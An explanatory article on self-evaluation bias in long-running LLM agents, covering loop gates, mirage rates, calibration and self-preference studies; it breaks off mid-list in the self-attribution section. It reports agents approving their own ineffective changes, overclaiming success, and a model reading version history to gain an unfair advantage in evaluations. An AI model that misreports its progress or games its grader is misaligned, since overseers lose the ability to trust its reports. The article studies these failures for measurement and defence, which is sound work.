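# Self-evaluation bias in long-running LLM agents that judge their own task completion

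## Agents that work in cycles and decide when they are done

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is an LLM that also uses tools to edit files, run commands or operate a web browser, then reads the results and chooses its next step. Agents can now pursue one objective for a long time without a person approving each step. OpenAI moved a mode for such long-running work in its coding agent, Codex, out of the experimental stage on 21 May 2026 and promised that the work would continue "even across hours or days", as the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported.

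During a long run, someone or something has to decide whether the work is improving and when it is complete. Often the agent decides, and agents tend to judge their own work too kindly, which researchers call self-evaluation bias. In a one-off reply, this bias results in one bad answer, but in a long run errors compound because each round starts from work that was accepted earlier.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe a consumer web service that ran an agent for 61 rounds over about six weeks. The agent's own loop judged the rounds and counted a new piece of analysis as success. It accepted all 57 rounds that it evaluated. Over the same weeks, visits, signups, payments and search indexing stayed flat or at zero. This is one uncontrolled case, which Park and Choi offer only as motivation. A rule that rewards analysis would also mislead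 even a strict judge. But the case shows that a loop can record success in every round it evaluates while the service's results do not improve.

### One cycle, step by step

A model cannot run such a loop alone. A program around it, the harness, sends it the text it needs, carries out the edits and commands it requests, stores the results and starts the next round. One round is a cycle. Park and Choi built a test version of an everyday task, in which an agent edits a signup page so that more visitors sign up. A cycle on that task goes roughly like this:

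1. Read the state. The agent receives the goal, the current page and notes from earlier cycles, such as the reason for the last rejection.
2. Propose. The agent picks a change, for example a customer's testimonial above the signup button.
3. Act. The agent edits the files, which produces a candidate version of the page.
4. Judge. A rule or evaluator, the gate, decides whether the candidate is better than the live version.
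5. Keep or undo. If the gate accepts, the candidate goes live. If it rejects, the harness restores the last accepted version.
6. Record. The harness logs the verdict and the reason for it.
7. Continue or stop. The run ends when a judge declares the goal met, when the budget of cycles, time or money runs out, or when a person steps in.

In one of Park and Choi's runs, the gate relied only on the agent's claim that its change had helped. A simulator that the agent could not reach counted how many of a fixed group of artificial visitors would sign up, but the gate did not receive that count.

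| Cycle | Change | Agent's verdict | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two steps from the signup process | Better | 47 |
| 2 | New headline and a clear signup button | Better | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | Better | 104 |
| 4 | Added text about other customers above the button | Better | 98 |
| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | Better | 97 |
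| 6 | Added a testimonial from a named customer | Better | 91 |

The log recorded six improvements, but the page gained 71 signups in three cycles and lost 13 in the next three. Park and Choi suggest that the early changes were both plausible and effective, and that once the agent had used those up, its changes were only plausible. The size of the losses depends on their simulator, which scores a page on four properties: a clear signup button, page size, number of steps and length of text. A testimonial might help on a real site, but the agent had no way of finding out whether it helped or hurt.

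The transcript is the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did, including its own account of the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, an agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The database is the ground truth, the measure that everyone agrees to treat as correct. The transcript also contains the raw output of tools, such as test results, which deserves more trust than the agent's summary of it, provided the agent ran the right test.

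A long run can exceed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that Codex may compact a long session, summarising what is relevant and dropping less relevant details. Other harnesses clear the window and start a fresh agent with a handoff file. In both designs, later cycles work from a written account of the earlier ones, and a mistaken "done" in that account looks just like a correct one. Anthropic's 2026 account of its long coding runs also reports that some models began wrapping up early as they neared what they took to be their context limit. This behaviour was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5.

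### Two verdicts, three possible judges

In each cycle, an agent judges whether its change improved the work and whether the task is finished. These judgments are easy to confuse, but the first compares two versions of the work, while the second compares the current version with the goal. An agent can get one right and the other wrong, as when it correctly reports that a page loads faster but wrongly reports that the page now meets the speed target. A change wrongly judged an improvement stays in the work, and later cycles build on it, whereas wrongly judging the task finished ends the run and leaves somebody with incomplete work.

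Some tasks have no natural finish. A signup page could always be a little better, so only the budget ends the run. Searching for software bugs is similar. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes this problem with Codex. When told only to find bugs in a project, the model could not determine when it was done, so it kept going, reported bugs of no practical importance and wasted its budget. On other runs it reported "no bugs found", which the security company's engineers learned to treat as an intermediate result.

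Either verdict can come from the agent itself, another model that reads text, or a measurement outside the agent's control. The agent is the cheapest judge, and it judges a change with its own reasons for making it still in context. A text-reading judge is a separate model call that receives the transcript, the files or a list of the edits. An outside measurement can be a count of signups, a database query or a set of tests that the agent cannot alter. People can also judge, but Anthropic's guide to evaluation lists them as expensive and slow, which rules out using them in every cycle of an overnight run.

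These judges work from different information. If the agent writes that signups rose, a judge that only reads the text can assess whether the claim is plausible and fits the edits, but not whether it is true. Park and Choi point out that this limit does no harm when the text contains the answer, such as whether a program compiles or a file exists. Whether signups rose, however, depends on what visitors do, which the text does not contain. Outside measurement also has a weakness, because it rewards whatever it counts. The simulator credited the agent for removing a verification step, although on a real site some of the extra signups could be worthless unverified accounts.

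### Loops built on self-assessment

The idea that a model could improve its work by judging it took hold in 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model the jobs of writer, critic and editor. The model M writes a first draft y₀ for an input x. It then writes feedback on the current draft, and a new draft based on everything so far:

fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

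Here p_fb and p_refine are the instructions for each job, and ‖ joins pieces of text. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. The basic algorithm replaces each draft with the next one without first checking that the new draft is better.

Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, as measured by human preference, automatic metrics or GPT-4's preference. The exception was mathematics, where gains were 0.2 points or less because ChatGPT's feedback on the answers was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. It solved only 74.8% of the problems unaided, so if both figures describe the same answers, it approved at least three quarters of its wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains rose above 5 points.

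*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the loop to agents that act. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes down lessons for the next try. The cycle repeats until the evaluator judges an attempt correct. The evaluator changed with the task. For trivia questions, it compared the agent's answers with the correct ones, which is an outside measurement. In a text-based household game, a handwritten rule flagged attempts that repeated themselves or ran too long, and the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. For programming, the agent wrote up to six of its own tests and stopped when its code passed them.

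Those self-written tests raised accuracy from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but accuracy fell from 80% to 77% on another set, MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to wrong programs passing the agent's tests. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, an agent that reflected on its code without testing it solved 52%, fewer than the 60% it solved in a single attempt, because it could not tell when its code was already correct and introduced errors by continuing to change it.

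*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then examined how much of the reported progress came from self-assessment. Several earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had the chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

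The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions, so the 6.5-point drop amounts to 13 answers, and with a gentler review prompt GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point. All these models are also long out of date, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The comparison still holds as a matter of method, because the same loop helped or harmed results depending on what decided when to stop.

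### How current products decide that a goal is met

Developers soon began using scripts to keep agents iterating on a task, and nicknamed this the "Ralph loop". Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described the goal command in Codex as OpenAI's version of the loop, in which the agent continues until it judges the goal complete or exhausts its budget. According to OpenAI's documentation, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, which Codex itself uses to decide whether the task is complete.

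According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the prompts that start each new turn tell the model to compare the goal with changed files, test results, benchmark output or similar evidence before marking it complete. Running out of budget does not count as completion. If the agent uses no tools in a continuation turn, the harness does not automatically start another. The guide also warns against goals like "improve performance" and recommends a numerical target on a named benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. These measures leave less room for error, but the model that did the work still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

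Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also stops by default when the working model judges the work done, but its goal command gives that decision to a second model. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this small, fast model reads the user's condition and the conversation after each turn, then answers "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. It does not run commands or open files. Anthropic explains that a condition such as "all tests in this folder pass" works because the working agent runs the tests and the result appears in the conversation. Users who want an outside measurement can attach their own script, called a "Stop hook", which runs after every turn and decides whether the agent may stop.

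Both goal commands address whether the task is finished. The working agent still judges whether a particular edit made things better, unless the user builds a gate for that.

### Four explanations for a wrong verdict

When a loop records success but the outcome has not improved, at least four things could have gone wrong. They call for different remedies, and none requires an intent to deceive.

An agent may favour its own work when judging it. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a human observer could see that it was mediocre. If this bias is the problem, a judge that did not produce the work should rate it more strictly.

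The judge may be unable to see the outcome. Even a fair and skilled judge that reads a signup page does not know how visitors will respond to a testimonial. In that case, giving the judge the signup count would help much more than improving its judgment.

The score may be noisy. Suppose 1,000 people see the old page, another 1,000 see a new page that is no better, and each person has a 5% chance of signing up. About one time in six, the new page will get at least ten more signups by chance, and a gate that only compares the counts will accept it.

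The report may also misstate what the agent did. An agent can write that it tested the form on a phone when it did not, and a summary shortened to save space can omit a failure. A judge that reads the text may then reason correctly from a false account.

More than one of these causes can operate in the same cycle, and it is rarely clear from a log which ones did. In the signup run above, the agent had made the edits it described, and chance played no part because the simulator reused the same visitors and random draws in every cycle. That leaves favouritism and the missing signup count. Their effects can't be separated in this run because the agent judged its own work and had no count.

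## Measuring the gap between reported and real progress

A log of verdicts alone cannot reveal how often a gate is wrong. It also needs the true change in each cycle, which is the ground-truth score of the agent's candidate minus the score of the version it would replace. This change, written Δ, is either above zero or not, and the gate either accepts or rejects, so every cycle belongs in one of four groups:

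| | Δ above zero | Δ zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | a | b |
| Rejected | c | d |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- Mirage rate = b / (a + b), the share of accepted cycles that did not help.
- Acceptance rate given a true change of zero or below = b / (b + d).
- Acceptance rate given a positive true change = a / (a + c).
- False-rejection rate = c / (a + c), the share of real improvements that the gate turned away.

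Park and Choi originally planned to count an accepted cycle as a mirage only if its change was exactly zero. Under that definition, a gate could repeatedly accept harmful changes and still have a mirage rate of zero, as every gate in their experiment would have. They widened the definition and disclosed the revision.

A fifth measure, the loss from the best state, is the highest score of any accepted version minus the final score. In the signup run described earlier, the page peaked at 104 signups and ended at 91, a loss of 13.

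### An invented log of eight cycles

The numbers below are invented. The score starts at 50, and each accepted change adds its effect to the score. Three gates receive the same eight proposals: a self-verdict that accepts everything, a judge that makes some mistakes, and a perfect gate that accepts only real improvements.

| Cycle | True change | Score with self-verdict | Judge's decision | Score with judge | Score with perfect gate |
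|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 60 | Accept | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | +4 | 64 | Accept | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | −3 | 61 | Accept | 61 | 64 |
| 4 | 0 | 61 | Reject | 61 | 64 |
| 5 | +2 | 63 | Accept | 63 | 66 |
| 6 | −5 | 58 | Accept | 58 | 66 |
| 7 | −1 | 57 | Reject | 58 | 66 |
| 8 | +3 | 60 | Reject | 58 | 69 |

| Measure | Self-verdict | Judge | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage rate | 4/8 | 2/5 | 0/4 |
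| Acceptance when Δ is zero or below | 4/4 | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| Acceptance when Δ is positive | 4/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| False-rejection rate | 0/4 | 1/4 | 0/4 |
| Best score | 64 | 64 | 69 |
| Final score | 60 | 58 | 69 |
| Loss from best state | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The judge has a lower mirage rate than the self-verdict but a worse final score. The two differed only on cycles 4, 7 and 8, which the judge rejected. Those cycles were worth 0, −1 and +3 points, so rejecting them lowered the final score by two. The mirage rate doesn't reflect this because it excludes rejected cycles, and it also counts a one-point loss the same as a five-point loss. A gate that accepted only cycle 5 would have a mirage rate of zero and finish at 52.

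The judge accepted 3/4 of the good changes and 2/4 of the bad ones, so it has some ability to tell them apart, while the self-verdict has none. But eight cycles is a very small sample. If the judge had accepted cycle 8, it would have finished at 61 and beaten the self-verdict.

The mirage rate also depends on what the agent proposes. If p is the share of proposals that do not help, α the acceptance rate for those proposals and β the acceptance rate for real improvements, then

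mirage rate = pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

Suppose a judge accepts 40% of useless or harmful proposals (α = 0.4) and 80% of useful ones (β = 0.8). Its mirage rate, the share of accepted proposals that are useless or harmful, is 25% when 40% of all proposals are useless or harmful, and 67% when 80% are. Proposals can deteriorate this much within a run. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. On a task of sorting questions by type, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites helped, but across all tasks, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites did. The mirage rate can therefore climb late in a run even if the judge hasn't got worse, so α and β are a better basis for comparing gates.

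The effects of real changes rarely just add up, and rejecting one change influences what the agent tries next. In Park and Choi's experiment, each gate had its own runs and proposals, so only averages over repeated runs can be compared across gates.

### When the gate uses a score

Many loops accept a change because it raised a score on a set of test items. For these, Hu and Tang define two quantities:

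inflation = score used for selection − held-out score of the same version

overstatement = reported gain − held-out gain

The overstatement also equals the final version's inflation minus the starting version's. In another invented example, the starting version scores 50 on the selection items and 52 on held-out items, and the final version scores 75 and 62. The reported gain is 25 points and the held-out gain is 10, so the overstatement is 15. This matches the final version's inflation of 13 minus the starting version's inflation of −2. The overstatement is larger than the final version's inflation because the selection items happened to be slightly hard for the starting version, which is common when there are few of them.

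### When the judge gives a probability

A judge can also estimate how likely it is that the work is correct. Its calibration error is

calibration error = average predicted chance of success − actual success rate

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked each model to review solutions that an agent running on the same model had written for 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its solutions an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were, a gap of 38 percentage points.

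An average can hide errors that cancel out. When Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chances of success three quarters of the way through a task, its average estimate was 10 points too low. Kaddour and colleagues then grouped the predictions by confidence level, compared predicted with actual success in each group, and found a typical gap of 21 points.

Calibration error also does not reveal whether a judge can tell good work from bad. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does. Pick one successful run and one failed run at random. The AUROC is the chance that the judge gave the successful run the higher score, with ties counting half:

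AUROC = P(success scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a judge predicts a 90% and an 80% chance of success for two runs that succeeded, and 85%, 70% and 60% for three that failed. The successful run has the higher prediction in five of the six pairs of one successful and one failed run, so the AUROC is 0.83. The average prediction is 77% and the success rate is 40%, a calibration error of 37 points. The judge's predictions are far too high, but its ranking is useful, and subtracting 37 points from every prediction would correct the average.

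GPT-5.2 Codex had almost the same calibration error and an AUROC of only 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.70 that includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Kaddour and colleagues almost eliminated the calibration error by rescaling its predictions afterwards, but this couldn't improve the AUROC because rescaling preserves the order of the predictions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports better ranking by other agents. Three methods of asking them for their confidence all gave figures that were too high as probabilities but still useful for ranking.

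*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the probability that the whole run will succeed, since many different next steps can lead to a correct solution. It also separates real foresight from the effects of task difficulty and of how far the run has progressed. A judge that only recognises easy tasks will get an AUROC above 0.5 across a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if it cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

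### What a valid measurement needs

Every measure above is only as accurate as the ground truth behind it, so the monitor, the program that records the outcomes, should play no part in the gate. When a score decides which changes are kept, the loop tends to keep versions that scored well by chance or by exploiting the score's flaws. Park and Choi's monitor measured every candidate, including the rejected ones, which is necessary for calculating a false-rejection rate. Their outcome gate used the same simulator as the monitor, so its mirage rate was zero by definition. Testing whether the changes it accepted were worthwhile would have required a different measurement.

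Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, require independence in two respects. The tasks must have played no part in choosing changes, and the grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge inside the loop. Let B be the number of points by which the loop's judge overrates a version, for example because it likes long answers, and let λ be the fraction of this bias that the outside grader shares. Then, on average,

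measured gain = true gain + λ × (increase in B)

If the bias grew by 10 points during the run and the outside grader shares half of that increase, the measured gain will be 5 points too high, even on entirely new tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends using a different judge for the final result, such as a more capable model or one with different scoring criteria. That may not be enough. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's judge learned to accept wrong answers that judges from other model families also accepted. The grader must also stay the same throughout. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if the grader changes along with the system, a higher score may only reflect a different standard.

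Many published studies don't even report results on separate tasks. Among 90 studies of systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues found that 60% reported results on tasks that weren't used for selection. Most of that count came from an AI-assisted reading of the papers. In a random sample that people also coded, the share was 45%.

The agent must not be able to read or modify the ground truth. An agent that can read hidden tests can write code that passes those tests and does little else. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by examining the version history left from earlier attempts. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping grading scripts, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the environment where the agent works.

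Park and Choi tested this separation. They put the agent and the simulator on networks with no route between them. Before each run, a trusted program fetched a secret string from the simulator's server. It then confirmed that the agent could not fetch the string, even with the exact address, and could not read the simulator's records from its own files. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it. These checks rule out the most direct routes, but an agent that receives the exact signup count after every cycle could still, over a very long run, work out what the simulator rewards.

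Logs should be append-only, because if an agent can replace last week's "no change in signups" with a more flattering summary, nobody can reconstruct the rates afterwards. Park and Choi recommend append-only logs based on their six-week field case, but did not test how much difference they make.

Finally, the starting version needs to be scored again at the end, under the same conditions as the final one. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged model twice on the same 200 maths problems. On the second test, it appeared to have learned to solve six and forgotten how to solve nine. Much of this came from the server processing many requests together, since sending them one at a time removed three quarters of the changed verdicts in a further test. On a live website, a holiday or a new advertising campaign could also change the score, and a comparison with last month's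 score would include that change in the agent's apparent progress. Rescoring both versions removes this error but not random error. When Hu and Tang scored both versions on 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain.

### When a gate accepts almost everything

Few teams have a monitor from the first day, but every harness can count acceptances. An acceptance rate near 100%, like the 57 out of 57 in Park and Choi's field case, is a warning sign because most plausible ideas do not work. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas tested in experiments at Microsoft improved their target metric, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. Bing (2013), Microsoft's search engine, reported an even lower success rate. If each proposal had an independent one-in-three chance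 of helping, six real improvements in a row would happen about once in 700 attempts.

A gate that always accepts also provides no information. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, excluded two of four agent designs from an analysis of false claims because they reported success every time they finished, whatever the outcome. Random noise is less likely to explain such a high acceptance rate, at least when a proposal must set a new record on a fixed set of items to be accepted. Chen and colleagues calculate that, under this rule, a loop with no real improvements and independent errors would accept about 3 of 25 proposals.

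Still, a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that the gate is too lenient. Early proposals often do help, as the first rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiment did. An agent may also test ten versions and submit only the best. And Microsoft's figures come from people improving mature websites, which may be harder than fixing a new program with a long list of known bugs. A low rate doesn't prove that the gate judges well either, because a gate could reject half the proposals at random. A more direct check is to run the same loop with proposals that cannot help, or with shuffled feedback, which Chen and colleagues call a null control. If the gate accepts as many changes as before, its verdicts are little evidence of real progress.

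### Where the ground truth comes from

No source of ground truth is cheap, fast and complete.

| Source | Cost | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Effort to write and maintain, then little per run | Seconds to hours | Anything without a test, and correct work in an unexpected form |
| Database state | Low once each task has a known correct end state | Seconds | How the agent reached that state |
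| Held-out items | Many labelled examples if differences are small | Minutes to hours | Real uses that do not resemble the items |
| Human ratings | High | Hours to weeks | What users will actually do |
| Live users | Enough traffic, and harm from bad changes | Days to weeks | Small effects on small sites, and value that the metric leaves out |

Hidden tests can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness. If the original grader had been used to decide which changes to accept, it could have rejected many good ones.

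A database shows whether a refund exists, but not whether the agent checked the customer's identity first. Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark counted as successes. A benchmark can also count a good result as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result than the expected one.

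Human ratings are suitable for judging quality, such as whether an essay is clear, but they are much weaker at predicting behaviour. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a contest to guess which of six designs for a property search box would win a test with live visitors. Only 3 of 21 people picked the winner, which raised referral revenue by almost 10%.

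Live tests can take days or weeks to answer such questions. One Microsoft test of extra advertisements ran for 12 days on 5% of the visitors to its US home page and detected a 0.35% drop in the click rate. Another test took 16 days and a million visitors, and a test of whether people came back to a video site took eight weeks. An agent that finishes one cycle an hour would complete 288 cycles in 12 days, so it can't wait for a live test in each cycle. A team can use a faster measurement in the gate and, every few weeks, test the accumulated changes against the starting version on live users, which catches a bad run, though late.

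## Why a model rates its own work too highly

An agent that decides whether to keep its own change can be too lenient in several ways. It may rate its own text above equally good text by others (self-preference). It may rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the agent's own (self-attribution bias). Or it may expect most attempts to succeed, whoever made them (overconfidence). Using another model as the judge may avoid self-preference, and judging in a fresh conversation may avoid self-attribution bias, but the judge can still be overconfident in both cases.

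### Does a model recognise its own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 news articles with two summaries each, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. In separate tests, they asked each model which summary was better and which one it had written. All three favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

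They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with accuracy. As a check, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing summaries by length or number of vowels, and found the same linear relationship. They also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary was labelled as theirs. There was no clear effect on the other set or for Llama 2.

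Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference. Training a model to pick its own summary when asked who wrote it might also make it pick that summary when asked which is better. The ability to recognise one's own text may not be common to all models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

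### Familiar text

A model could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour text that is familiar, meaning predictable, to them. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th one given everything before it. If the model assigned every one a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A model tends to write words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity. A general preference for predictable text would therefore look like self-preference.

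Wataoka and colleagues first measured the bias against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.52, is GPT-4's bias score, the highest of the eight models. Three models had negative scores, so they underrated their own answers. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

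The researchers then compared answers of similar perplexity. Four of the six models they could test chose their own answers about as often as other models', as the familiarity account predicts. But they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested for the model with the largest bias.

Żatuchin's re-analysis of an experiment by Laurito and colleagues suggests that models strongly favour model-written text but have little or no extra preference for their own. In the experiment, five models described products, research papers and films, then chose between a model's description and a person's. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing, while people chose them only 36% of the time. After adjusting for each text's appeal to all five models and the chooser's general preference for model-written text,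 Żatuchin found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.8 to 4.6. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. If the finding holds for current models, replacing the judge with another company's model would not remove this bias, because both models may favour the same kind of prose.

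*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against the familiarity account. The researchers had ten models, most of them released in 2026, each pick 20 story ingredients, such as a character or a setting, from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences. Because the models did not write the sentences, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. Each model still had typical choices, and a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers argue that if familiarity drives self-preference, each judge should favour its own selections.

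When Chae and colleagues had models blindly rate selections of story ideas on a seven-point scale, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models', while a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points lower. Most of these gaps reflected quality, since good selections got high scores from most judges. After adjusting for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This is only indirect evidence against Wataoka and colleagues, because the study did not measure perplexity, and a typical choice of story ideas is not the same as predictable wording.

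### When the model's own answer really is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are right. This is hard to test with summaries and chat replies because nobody can say for certain which one is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used maths, factual and programming questions whose answers a program can check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The better a model answered the questions, the better it judged the answers, and much of its preference for its own answers was justified.

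On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model was rarely the one that was wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, and it prefers its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. Its self-preference is then justified in 95 of 99 cases, or 96%, but it has also preferred its own answer in four of the five cases where that answer was wrong. An agent that makes few mistakes can look like a reliable judge of its work and still miss most of the mistakes it does make.

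Favouritism is only one possible reason for keeping a wrong answer. A problem that a model got wrong is usually one that it finds hard, so it may also struggle to see that another answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations with a control. They took questions that the judge had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and had the judge vote again:

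extra preference for itself = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong maths answers and other models' wrong answers with the same better answers. It gave its own a 54% chance of winning and the others about 34%, so its extra preference for itself was 20 points. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as summaries, Roytburg and colleagues used other models' verdicts to decide which text was worse.

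| Judge and task | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Extra preference for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54% | 20 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 36% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, programming | 15% | 1 point |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | −23 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The last row of the table comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment. In that repeat, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own worse summary than another model's worse summary, which is the opposite of self-preference. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were worse.

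The 10.4% is an average of widely differing figures. Most of the judges were small, older models, and the remaining bias was often larger in the bigger ones. Some of the figures for the bigger models are based on few cases, such as only 20 wrong answers for Qwen2.5-72B in maths. The direction of the bias also varies between models. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other.

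A wrong answer does the same damage to an agent loop whether the judge accepted it because it favoured its own work or because the problem was too hard. But if difficulty is the main cause, a different judge of similar ability will make many of the same mistakes. Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they applied their control, and some Qwen models became more biased.

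### Changing the model's internal activations

If self-preference has a distinct representation inside a model, it might be possible to remove it directly. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations, the long lists of numbers a model uses to process text, while Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used votes from three other models on which summary was better to identify when Llama's choice of its own was unjustified. They then tried to correct this bias by steering, which means adding numbers to the model's activations during later comparisons. In one method, they added a multiple of the difference between the average activations from fair choices and from biased ones. In another, they used optimisation to search for the numbers to add.

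Three of the four tested versions reversed 97% of the unjustified self-preferences, while adding a reminder about the bias to the judge's instructions reversed none. But the versions made by averaging also reversed 87 to 93% of the justified self-preferences, as one would expect if they mostly pushed the judge towards the other summary without helping it tell which was better. The better of the optimised versions still reversed about half of the judge's correct choices. Ordinary further training fixed only 49% of the unjustified choices, but it changed only about one in ten correct ones.

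### The same patch in a different place

Self-preference concerns a choice between texts. In a coding loop, there is often only one patch, a set of edits to a program, and the agent has just written it. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this structure to compare ratings of the same work in different places:

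- Fresh context: the patch appears in the user's message in a new conversation.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
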